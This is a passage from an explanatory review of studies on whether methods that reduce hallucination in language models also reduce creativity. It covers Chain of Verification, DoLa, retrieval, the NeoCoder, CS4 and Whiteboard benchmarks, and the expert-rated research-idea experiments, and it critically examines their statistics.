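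1. The model drafts an answer, which lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg among others.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions and finds that Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It writes a new list without them.

In the better versions, the model answers the checking questions without seeing the draft, because otherwise it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. The method works because a model can fail to use what it knows when it writes a long answer. In one test, only about 17% of the entries in the model's lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. The model can still confirm a falsehood if its own knowledge is wrong, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented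 Generation* (2026) points out.

Dhuliawala and colleagues found that checking removed some true content along with the false. With Llama 65B, the average number of false entries in a list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, while the number of true ones fell from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4% as the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. This means supported facts fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, and unsupported ones from roughly 7.3 to 3.5. On another set of questions with several answers, the model found more of the right answers after checking, so checking does not always reduce true content.

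DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", changes word probabilities as the model writes (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). It builds on the observation that facts often emerge in a model's later layers. In the paper's example about the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence, while the probability of "Olympia" rises in the later layers. DoLa raises the probability of words that, like "Olympia", become more likely from earlier to later layers.

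At each step, the program finds the earlier layer M whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer N. It then gives each token x the score

log(q_N(x) / q_M(x))

where q_N(x) and q_M(x) are the token's probabilities at the two layers, and converts the scores back into probabilities. If "Seattle" has 40% at both layers while "Olympia" goes from 5% to 35%, their scores are log 1 and log 7, which makes "Olympia" seven times as likely as "Seattle". A cut-off excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability at the final layer. Without it, a word that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would get an enormous score.

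Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points across four sizes of Llama.

In retrieval, a search program compares the user's request with a collection of texts and adds the closest matches to the prompt, so the model can draw on them as well as on its training. Banerjee and colleagues used a collection of coding tutorials, software documentation, code repositories and programming solutions, and added the three best matches. They used retrieval only for programming because they had no obvious collection to search when the task was fiction.

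### How the study measured creativity

For programming, Banerjee and colleagues used NeoCoder, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*. NeoCoder contains 199 easy problems from the competition site Codeforces, with 30 correct human solutions to each. The constraints come from GPT-4, which solves a problem and then, in a second request, identifies the techniques in the solution, such as a for-loop. GPT-4 then tries the problem again with one of those techniques banned, up to five times.

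Besides the convergent score for working programs that respect the bans, NeoCoder gives a divergent score for unfamiliar techniques, which is the average over all programs of

|A \ H| / |A|

where A is the set of techniques in the model's program and H is the set of techniques in any of the human solutions. If a program uses three techniques and only recursion is missing from the human solutions, it scores one third.

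Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4's divergent score rose from 4.5% with no bans to 15.3% with five, while its convergent score fell from 16.2% to zero. They warn that hallucinated solutions can score highly for divergence, so they also multiply the two scores for each program. Banerjee and colleagues report the two scores separately.

The story experiments used *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 writes a base story from a short instruction, and the model under test revises it to meet 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints. The idea is that a model can answer a vague request by retelling a story from its training data, but it is unlikely to have seen one that meets 39 specific requirements.

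The convergent score on CS4, called quality under n constraints, is

QUC_n = (coherence rating / 5) × (share of the n constraints that the story meets)

The divergent score is based on repeated phrases. A program counts the sequences of two, three and four words in the story, and calculates

(unique pairs / all pairs) × (unique triples / all triples) × (unique quadruples / all quadruples)

The score for "the sea was calm and the sea was grey" is 6/8 × 6/7 × 6/6, or about 0.64. It measures how varied the wording is, which is only part of what makes a story original. A string of random words would get a perfect score, and a dull plot told without repetition would also score well.

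### What happened to variety

Convergent creativity barely changed with any of the methods. The table shows Banerjee and colleagues' results for divergent creativity as percentage changes from the same model's score without the method. Each range covers results for different numbers of constraints.

| Model | Chain of Verification, code | Chain of Verification, stories | DoLa, code | DoLa, stories | Retrieval, code |
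|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to +12.5% | +5% to +8% | −2.5% to −1% | down to −8% | −3% to +1.5% |
| Llama 8B | +2% to +4% | +5% to +8% | −1% to −0.5% | −3% to −2% | down to −5% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2% to +4% | not tested | −1% to −0.5% | not tested | −0.5% to +1.5% |
| Mistral 7B | −3% to +2% | about +2% | −2.5% to +3% | −3% to −2% | −2.5% to +2.5% |

Llama 70B, which they tested only on code, lost up to 1% with DoLa and gained up to 3% with retrieval.

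Chain of Verification mostly raised divergent creativity, DoLa mostly lowered it a little, and retrieval had no consistent effect. The changes are relative, so they are smaller than they look. If a model started at GPT-4's 15.3%, a gain of 12.5% would take it to 17.2%, and a gain of 3% would take it to 15.8%. Each figure averages only three runs, so many of the changes of one or two per cent could be due to chance.

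Banerjee and colleagues suggest that checking questions push a model to consider more solutions instead of settling on its first. They did not isolate the cause, and there are simpler explanations. Chain of Verification gives the model a second attempt, so asking it to rewrite the answer without any checking might have had the same effect. The method can also shorten answers, as the biographies show. Shorter stories have less room to repeat phrases, so they can score better on the CS4 measure without containing a new idea. Lu and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested another form of self-correction on NeoCoder with GPT-3.5. It improved convergent creativity but sometimes reduced divergent creativity.

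Banerjee and colleagues blame the retrieval result on poor matches. Codeforces problems are framed as short stories, while the collection was mostly technical documentation, so the search often returned documents without the algorithmic idea the problem needed. If so, the result is only weak evidence about the effect of retrieving useful documents.

### Creativity signals in the early layers

DoLa's small but fairly consistent losses led Banerjee and colleagues to suspect that it was subtracting something creativity depends on. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether a model's program would count as divergently creative. Probes on early layers predicted this better than probes on later ones.

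They then tried to reverse the effect by adding a term to DoLa's score. For each token, the term adds half the token's log-probability at each of the five layers most correlated with creativity and subtracts half its log-probability at each of the five least correlated. This raised divergent creativity in Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering convergent creativity. They tested only Llama 8B on stories.

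The choice of layers seems to matter. Choosing Qwen-Coder's layers with probes trained on Llama's programs did not improve divergent creativity, but using probes trained on Qwen-Coder's own programs did. This makes it less likely that just any disturbance of the probabilities would have worked.

The probes are weaker evidence that creativity resides in the early layers. They worked best after the model had been given about 40% of a finished program, which may already contain the unusual technique, so a probe could be detecting the technique instead of predicting it. The loss of variety under DoLa also has two other possible explanations. DoLa's cut-off removes the least likely words, whereas the ordinary models in the comparison could choose any word. Chuang and colleagues also found that DoLa sometimes repeats earlier sentences, which they countered with a penalty on repetition, and such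 repeats would directly lower the CS4 score.

The amplified version also partly undoes a method meant to make models more factual. Neither NeoCoder nor CS4 can show whether the models then made more false statements.

### What the study did not measure

Banerjee and colleagues did not measure hallucination on any of the tasks where they measured creativity. NeoCoder detects programs that fail, but a program can fail without stating anything false. The stories in CS4 are meant to be made up, so almost nothing in them could count as a hallucination.

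The study therefore shows how variety changes when a model uses methods that reduced hallucination in other experiments, often with other models, but it does not show that they reduced hallucination here. For example, if the retrieved documents were irrelevant, retrieval may have changed neither errors nor variety, which would be no evidence against a trade-off. Chain of Verification is better evidence because variety mostly rose, but a full test would also have to show that errors fell in the same answers.

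Even so, the results do not contradict those of He and colleagues. Raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities regardless of which answers are true, so it tends to bring in both right and wrong alternatives. Chain of Verification checks a finished draft and removes claims that fail. It can leave unusual ideas in place, and the rewrite can introduce new ones. The two studies also measure creativity differently, since only correct answers earn credit in the trivia experiment, while a program can get a high divergent score on NeoCoder even if it doesn't work.

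Mixing the languages a model reasons in can also make its answers more varied without adding sampling noise. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models that did their intermediate reasoning in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave answers about as diverse as when they reasoned in English at 2.0.

### Errors and good ideas on the same tasks

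*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the missing test. The researchers gave six models 100 open-ended problems in ten scientific fields and collected ten answers to each. Language models scored the answers, and people checked the classifications.

An answer counted as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for originality and for value, and at least 3 for feasibility. An answer can meet these thresholds without being false, so "high-scoring idea" is a better name. A "defective hallucination" was an answer with factual errors, faulty logic or serious violations of scientific principles. The table shows the percentage of high-scoring ideas, then the percentage of defective answers. The first column is the baseline, which used a strict prompt requiring factual accuracy and a temperature of 1.0.

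| Model | Strict prompt | Temperature 0.4 | With retrieval | Relaxed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6 / 1.2 | not adjustable | 49.0 / 0.2 | 71.1 / 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 / 3.2 | 12.4 / 1.4 | 9.8 / 2.2 | 22.2 / 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 / 1.3 | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 18.6 / 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9 / 5.0 | 2.2 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 3.5 | 8.3 / 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.2 / 8.7 | 4.7 / 7.9 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.3 / 4.5 |
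| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.0 / 1.7 | 6.6 / 0.9 | 4.8 / 1.3 | 10.4 / 1.2 |

Lowering the temperature reduced both kinds of answer in all five models that allowed it, matching the pattern He and colleagues found. Retrieval also reduced both in every model. These results are evidence of a trade-off, and they suggest that retrieval had no consistent effect on NeoCoder because the documents were a poor match. Yang and colleagues used Wikipedia material and analyses of the principles behind each task, which were more likely to be relevant and may have kept the models closer to what is already known.

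However, the models differed widely in how many high-scoring ideas they lost as they became more accurate. With retrieval, GPT-4o lost less than a fifth of its high-scoring ideas and nearly all its defective answers, while Qwen2.5 72B lost two fifths of its high-scoring ideas and only about a quarter of its defective answers. Asking the models to think step by step reduced defective answers in all six, but the number of high-scoring ideas rose in one model, stayed level in another and fell slightly in the other four.

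The relaxed prompt, which encouraged innovation, produced more high-scoring ideas and fewer defective answers in every model. This is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between the two goals. When Yang and colleagues then added examples of good and bad answers to the relaxed prompt, GPT-4o produced 21.1% high-scoring ideas and 0.3% defective answers.

Some of the improvement may be superficial. The relaxed prompt asked for innovation and value, which the judges were scoring, so the models may have learned only to sound more original. Defective answers were also rare, so GPT-4o's drop from 1.3% to 0.5% is a difference of eight answers in a thousand. Average feasibility fell slightly in all six models under the relaxed prompt, but this doesn't show in the counts of high-scoring ideas because an idea needed only 3 out of 5 for feasibility to qualify.

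## Scoring the same answers for imagination and for error

Changing a model's settings shows the effect on one model at a time. Another approach is to collect many answers, score each one for imagination and error, and check whether the two scores are correlated.

*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with an invented account, with no intention to deceive. Drawing on collections of dialogue, the paper argues that people use stories to make sense of incomplete information, and that models may do something similar. If so, the tendency to make things up could be closely linked to the ability to write a coherent story, and training away that tendency could damage the ability.

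They measured how much each reply resembled a story, which they call its narrativity. The score is the probability that a classifier, trained on Reddit posts that experts had labelled, gives to the text being a story. These are the average scores in the three collections:

| Collection | Hallucinated replies | Partly hallucinated replies | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
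| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | no such label | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies had the highest average narrativity in every collection, but the relation is weak. In Sui and colleagues' regression, raising a reply's narrativity from 0.5 to 0.7 increases its predicted chance of being a hallucination from about 66% to 69%. They also say that hallucinated replies are more coherent, but their coherence regression measures how coherence relates to narrativity across all the replies and does not compare false replies with true ones. Narrativity explained almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 0 means none). With 65,287 replies, even a tiny association is statistically significant.

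A bigger problem is that many of these "hallucinations", those in FaithDial, came from human crowdworkers rather than language models. In an example from *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), one person asks, "Do you surf?" and the worker playing the expert replies that they love surfing and find it exhilarating. This counts as a partial hallucination because the Wikipedia sentence supplied to the worker contained nothing of the kind. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) audited the dialogues from which FaithDial comes and found that 50.9% of the hallucinations disclosed personal opinions, feelings or experiences. A classifier that looks for stories would probably score a remark about loving surfing higher than an encyclopedia fact, whether or not the remark was true.

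For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to write replies that sounded plausible but were wrong, such as one naming Steven Spielberg instead of Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*. The gap in narrativity is smallest in this dataset, at 0.017. Only BEGIN includes mistakes that models made without being asked to, and those models were GPT-2 and others of its generation. The study by Sui and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that storytelling and error share a mechanism in language models. They say that they cannot show that narrativity causes coherence, and that experiments with people would be needed to establish whether confabulated replies benefit anyone.

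### How Whiteboard scores an answer

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, directly tested the link between imagination and hallucination with a benchmark called Whiteboard. It covers 79 models from 18 providers, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A program scores the answers by fixed rules, using 103 signals such as how rare an idea is, whether a cited record exists and whether code passes hidden tests. Yang and colleagues had already scored each answer for both originality and defects, but they tested six models and used language models as judges.

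Every model answered the same 80 prompts once, with its reasoning mode turned off. The program could score 6,229 of the 6,320 possible answers. The models all got the same prompts because some prompts are much harder than others, and a model given easier ones would look better than it was.

Each prompt sets limits and allows invention within them. The story prompt *The Broken Compass* comes with a fact sheet about a building with flickering lights, whose visitors must get out without panicking. According to the sheet, the character Priya remembers left and right by touch, and the marble floor has raised cracks. One model had Priya feel the cracks and use them as a map to the exit. The sheet does not mention this solution, but it supports everything the solution relies on, so the story got a top score for imagination and no points for unsupported detail.

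Another story, *The Fog Market*, required a lost coin pouch to get back to its owner. The sheet says that Otto can identify coins by their weight. In the model's version, Otto recognised the coins as those used at Sima's spice stall, and Sima confirmed that the pouch belonged to a regular customer who always bought cumin. Whiteboard counted both steps as errors because the sheet supports neither. A customer who always buys cumin would be a good invention in ordinary fiction, but Whiteboard counts only novelty that the prompt permits as imagination.

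Tang and colleagues calculate each imagination score in three ways, which they call views. The raw view combines the signals for that kind of imagination. The other two are

gated score = raw score × support

residual score = gated score − β × errors

where support runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer stayed within the prompt's limits, β is a fixed fraction for each type of task, and "errors" is the average error score on that type of task. The program keeps the residual score between 0 and 1.

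Suppose a prompt asks for an analogy between an ant colony and a parcel-delivery firm. It lets the model carry over the principle that busy trails attract more traffic, but forbids it to state details about ants as facts about the firm. Two models propose the same clever routing rule, and Model B adds that the drivers leave a chemical trail. With invented scores and β set at 0.5, the calculation would be:

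| | Raw score | Support | Gated score | Errors | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The routing idea is equally inventive in both answers, and the raw scores are equal. Because of the false fact about the drivers, Model B loses half its imagination score in the gated view and three quarters in the residual view.

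### What the correlations show

Tang and colleagues compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of error, making 63 pairs. They calculated one correlation per pair in each of the three views, for a total of 189. Each correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, measures whether models that rank high for one kind of imagination also rank high for one kind of error.

With 189 tests, about nine would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance. Tang and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of tests and required each correlation to pass three times: without controls, controlling for any signals common to both scores, and controlling for the models' general capability. Twenty-three passed, and 22 of them were negative, so models with more of that kind of imagination made fewer of those errors.

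The table shows the strongest result for each kind of imagination and the raw-view result for the same pair.

| Kind of imagination | Task | Error | Strongest correlation | Raw view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Apply the structure of one system to another | Facts wrongly carried across | −0.81 | did not pass |
| Hypothesis | Explain a set of evidence records and cite them | Wrong or missing citations | −0.69 | did not pass |
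| Story | Write fiction from a fact sheet | Unsupported detail | −0.66 | −0.60 |
| Counterfactual | Work out the effects of one impossible premise | Impossible physics or causes | −0.61 | −0.56 |
| Code | Solve a problem with standard techniques banned | Conflict with the task's facts, such as invented functions | −0.60 | −0.52 |
| Association | Find unusual uses for an object, or objects with several given properties | – | none passed | none passed |
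| Problem-solving | Reach a goal with only the listed tools | – | none passed | none passed |

The 22 negative results come from only nine different pairs, because the same pair can pass in more than one view. No pair involving association passed in either direction. Association includes the unusual-uses task, which psychologists have long used to measure divergent creativity. The only positive result, +0.27, was between analogy and unsupported detail in the gated view. It barely passed, and Tang and colleagues treat it as an accident of the threshold.

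Tang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between imagination and error across the models' answers to each prompt separately. Fifty-five prompts had enough variation in their scores for this. All 55 correlations were negative, 54 of them significantly so, and the median was −0.63. The negative relation therefore does not depend on averaging the prompts together. But the 55 results are not independent, because they involve the same models and scoring rules. The probability they report for so many negative results, 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, is roughly the chance that 55 coin tosses all land on the same side, and it would apply only if the prompts were as independent as the tosses.

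Tang and colleagues also asked whether some kinds of unsupported content are more acceptable than others. Two people rated 6,640 answers without seeing the machine scores, and marked whether the task permitted the unsupported content they found. They judged about a fifth of it to be permitted invention rather than hallucination. The share ranged from 18.7% to 22.8% across kinds, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

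The even rate counts against the idea that one type of fabrication is especially suited to creative work. It is also a little surprising, since one would expect people to accept an invented detail in a story more readily than an invented citation. The raters may not have drawn such fine distinctions. They were also judging only whether the falsehoods were allowed, so their answers do not show whether any were useful.

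### Is imagination an antidote to hallucination?

Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is the "antidote" to hallucination. This is a causal claim, but they say in their discussion of limitations that their evidence is only correlational. There are also several reasons to think the correlations overstate the relation.

The most serious problem is that the imagination scores already reward models for avoiding errors. In the ant example, the false fact lowered Model B's imagination score and raised its error score, so the scoring rules created part of a negative correlation between the two. The two strongest results in the study, for analogy and hypothesis, passed only in the gated and residual views, where the support check has the most influence.

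The residual view adds a further problem because it subtracts errors from imagination and then correlates the result with errors. Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, describe how a measure X has a correlation of about −0.71 with Y − X even when X and Y are unrelated. By the same arithmetic, subtracting half the error score from an unrelated imagination score with the same spread gives a correlation of −0.45 with the error score. Chong and colleagues argue that such correlations are legitimate in stroke research, where the difference between two scores is a patient's recovery and so is of interest in itself. This defence applies less well here, because the question is whether imagination correlates with error, and imagination minus error is a different quantity.

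Tang and colleagues have some good replies. They designed the scores so that the signals of support for imagination were separate from the signals of error. Holding shared signals constant left the main correlations almost unchanged. An answer can also score high on both. Given the premise that footsteps glow for one minute, one model predicted flooring that makes the glow more or less visible and security systems that detect it. Whiteboard gave this answer top marks for imagination and for impossible physics, on the grounds that the prompt allowed no further magic. (A sensor that detects a visible glow does not seem very magical.)

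Five pairs passed in all three views, including the raw one, so the multiplication and subtraction cannot explain everything. But separate signals can still measure nearly the same thing. If one signal records that a story's details have support and another records that they lack it, the two will be strongly related even though no signal appears in both scores. Even the raw scores include some signals of support.

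The raw results are also the most fragile. When Tang and colleagues removed one provider's models at a time, as few as 17% of the raw results still passed. At least 70% still passed in the gated view and at least 86% in the residual view, the two views with the most built-in support checking.

*CREATE* (2026) tests associative creativity by having models build chains of factual relations. Its creativity score ignores truth and credits each chain for its quality and for how much it differs from the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher creativity score than GPT-5 but lower factual accuracy. This is the opposite of the pattern in Whiteboard, though it compares only two models. *CREATE* also reports that creativity scores fall as the required accuracy rises, which is inevitable because a stricter filter can only remove chains.

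#### Capability and human ratings

A second explanation for the negative correlations is that more capable models are both more imaginative and less prone to error. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between imagination and error when all kinds of each were combined. Controlling for answer length or model release date hardly changed it, but controlling for general capability weakened it to −0.09.

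They reply that their measure of capability partly measures imagination, so controlling for it removes some of what they were trying to study. This is a fair point for models without a score on Arena, a public leaderboard, because those models' capability is measured by averaging their other imagination scores. It applies less to models with an Arena score.

Their other reply is that all 22 negative results passed the same control, but results were counted only if they passed it. The size of the correlations after the control is more informative. The correlation between analogy and false transfer stayed at −0.81, and the one between story and unsupported detail weakened from −0.66 to −0.58. In the raw view, the correlation between story and contradicting the supplied context weakened from −0.51 to −0.32. Capability therefore accounts for most of the overall relation but not for all the relations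 between particular skills and the corresponding errors.

Human ratings give less support to the antidote claim. Whiteboard's scores agreed reasonably well with those of a rater whose judgements were not used to set up the scoring, with correlations across individual answers of 0.71 for imagination and 0.63 for error. But the correlation between the raters' imagination and error scores was only −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to +0.11). The same correlation in the machine's scores was −0.41, just outside that interval.

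Tang and colleagues suggest that a single rating from 0 to 4 may be too coarse to detect relations between particular kinds of imagination and error. They also accept that people have not confirmed a negative relation as strong as the one Whiteboard reports. The raters used the same written criteria, so their agreement cannot rule out a bias in those criteria.

The models also differed very little. Differences between prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variation in imagination scores, and differences between models for 0.41%. Even with every model answering the same prompts, Tang and colleagues could reliably tell apart only 54 of 1,653 pairs of models. They therefore draw conclusions about the models as a group and advise against ranking individual models.

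Both scores come from a single answer, so one botched answer can lower a model's imagination score and raise its error score. Random noise usually hides correlations, but here it can create a negative one. Sampling luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the overall correlation for 43 models strengthened from −0.33 at a temperature of 0.85 to −0.72 at zero.

#### Between models and within one model

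The results support only the more modest finding that, on these tasks, more imaginative models show no sign of fabricating more. The correlation is negative for every prompt, and the overall correlation is close to zero after controlling for capability. The human ratings are consistent with at most a slight positive relation. This is evidence against the strong version of the shared-mechanism claim, but only for models answering without a reasoning mode and for imagination that stays within the limits of a prompt.

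Tang and colleagues call their result a "within-model regularity", but each of their correlations compares different models, so the result provides much less evidence about whether making a particular model more accurate would make it less creative. To find a regularity within a model, they would have to collect many answers from it, or change it and measure both scores again. He and colleagues did something like this with the layers and temperature of small Llama models, and found that variety and error rose together.

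Among the six models Yang and colleagues tested, those with more high-scoring ideas under the strict prompt tended to give fewer defective answers (rank correlation −0.77), though six models are too few for this to be strong evidence. Yet lowering a model's temperature made both high-scoring ideas and defective answers rarer. A negative relation between models therefore does not rule out a trade-off within each of them.

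## Whether inventions that cannot yet be checked are worth anything

Whiteboard could separate clever inventions from unsupported ones because its prompts limited what the model could make up. Research has no such limits, and when a model proposes a new drug combination, nobody knows yet whether it will work. People most often claim that hallucinations are useful in cases like this.

*Position: Reframing Hallucination*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues strongly that some hallucinations are valuable. It separates Type I hallucinations, which are "factually inconsistent noise", from Type II, which are factually novel. On this view, valuable hallucinations look like errors only because people compare them with established knowledge, and training that penalises every departure from that knowledge suppresses the exploration that innovation needs. But a novel statement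 can contradict nothing on record and still be false, so someone has to test it to find out whether it is true.

### Conjectures and hallucinations

*Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025) describes hallucinations as false or misleading information "presented as fact", and then asks whether they could provide a steady stream of new conjectures. But a conjecture that a model labels as one is not presented as fact, so it is not a hallucination. If a model instead writes that a 2019 trial showed two drugs working together against a cancer, and there was no such trial, this is a hallucination even if the drugs turn out to work. Only a test can show what the idea is worth in either case, but with an honest label the researcher gets the same idea without wasting time looking for the trial.

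*Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* reports a laboratory test of this kind. The researchers asked GPT-4 for pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that might act together against a line of breast cancer cells more than against a line of non-cancerous breast cells. Three of the first 12 pairs had synergy scores above those of the positive controls. GPT-4 then proposed new pairs based on these results, and three of the four tested had positive synergy scores. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because a positive score is probably an easier standard than beating the controls. The success rate of randomly chosen pairs would help show how much GPT-4 contributed.

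The paper calls such ideas useful hallucinations because they may not be valid inferences from the training text. By that standard, a pharmacologist's new hypothesis would often be a hallucination too. The researchers asked for hypotheses and treated the output as hypotheses, so the model was allowed to invent.

### False descriptions of molecules

In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied text much closer to real hallucination. They asked seven models to describe molecules, which the models mostly did badly, and then tested whether the descriptions helped models predict the molecules' properties.

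Each molecule was represented by a SMILES string, a line of characters that encodes its atoms and bonds (ethanol is "CCO"). One model wrote a description from the string. A second prompt gave a model the string, the description and a yes/no question, such as whether the molecule can inhibit HIV replication. The other questions were about crossing the blood-brain barrier, failing clinical trials because of toxicity, side effects on the reproductive system or breast, and effects on mitochondria.

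The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a model rates "yes" as more likely for a random molecule that has the property than for a random one that lacks it. Guessing scores 50%. The table shows the average score across the five questions for prompts with no description, with facts from the chemical database PubChem, and with GPT-4o's descriptions, which helped most overall.

| Model answering | No description | PubChem facts | GPT-4o's description |
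|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.2 | 60.7 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.6 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | 44.1 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| ChemLLM 7B | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 56.1 | 55.3 |
| Average | 50.6 | 58.3 | 54.6 |

GPT-4o's descriptions raised the average by about 4 points, and PubChem's facts by nearly 8. In six of the seven models, the PubChem facts helped more than the descriptions from any generator. The comparison may be unfair, because the PubChem facts could include the compound's name, which might let a model recognise a known drug.

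Yuan and colleagues emphasise two larger gains, but both start from scores below chance. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 41.7 to 57.5 with Llama 3's descriptions, but reversing all the answers it gave without a description would have scored 58.3. Falcon3-Mamba, the one model that did better with hallucinated text than with PubChem facts, reached 53.7, and the same reversal would have scored 55.9. The descriptions may only have stopped these models from being systematically wrong.

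Some of the test sets were also small. Only 11 of the 148 molecules in the clinical-trial set had failed because of toxicity, so a model guessing could easily score 9 points above or below 50. That set accounted for nearly half of Falcon3-Mamba's average gain.

#### Falsehood or extra text?

Even if the gains are real, the false statements may not have caused them. A description also adds many words about chemistry to the prompt, and possibly some correct statements, either of which could change how a model answers.

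Yuan and colleagues measured hallucination by checking each description against one from MolT5, a model trained to describe molecules. GPT-4o's descriptions were 7.9% consistent with the reference and Llama 3.1's were 8.0%. Yet GPT-4o's descriptions raised scores by 4 points on average, while Llama 3.1's lowered them slightly. If false content caused the improvement, the two should have had similar effects. The measure also counts correct details as unsupported when MolT5 left them out, so GPT-4o's descriptions may have helped because of what they got right.

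Llama 3.1 scored highest (57.1) with descriptions it had written at a temperature of 0.1 and lowest (54.2) with those written at 0.9, which were also the least consistent with the reference. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that more errors in the descriptions improve the answers.

The researchers also examined the descriptions that helped Falcon3-Mamba, meaning those that led it to the right answer with more confidence than any baseline did. They found that 85% contained mistakes about the molecule's structure, and suggest that these mistakes act as "implicit counterfactuals" that help the model refine its picture of the molecule. But if most unhelpful descriptions contained the same mistakes, the 85% figure doesn't explain why some descriptions helped.

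Another possible explanation is that the text just made Falcon3-Mamba more inclined to say "no", because descriptions counted as helpful far more often when "no" was usually the right answer. On the HIV question, "no" is right for 96% of the molecules, and for six of the seven generators between 78% and 92% of descriptions counted as helpful. On the blood-brain barrier question, "no" is right for only 16%, and between 16% and 27% of descriptions counted as helpful.

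Three controls could separate these explanations: irrelevant text of the same length, descriptions swapped between molecules, and the same descriptions with their errors corrected. The study used none of them, so it shows that adding text sometimes helped weak predictors, but not that the false parts of the text were useful.

### Research ideas that experts rated

Research proposals are a better test of whether invention has value, because experts can judge them and then carry them out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; some did both. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics including mathematics, safety and factuality.

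The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. The system retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal, human or AI, in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right half the time.

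On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that held up in three statistical tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but both differences could easily be chance. When one of the researchers chose the best AI ideas by hand, their novelty score rose to 5.81 and their overall score to 5.34.

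The human writers and the AI system put unequal effort into their ideas. Of the 49 human writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI system generated 28,000 ideas across the seven topics and submitted 49. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, therefore describes the result as a comparison of two processes of generation and selection, and recommends that studies report how much of each went into the ideas that reviewers see. Only about 200 of every 4,000 generated ideas were distinct, so the system chose its 49 from roughly 1,400 distinct ideas, or about one in 29.

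The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them at random, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 71.9% for a set of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where reviewers can see experimental results. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalysed ratings of 98 of the ideas and estimated the correlation between reviewers at 0.415, with a 95% interval from 0.113 to 0.605.

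The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so an idea could score well without seeming especially practical.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas from the first study, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

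| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

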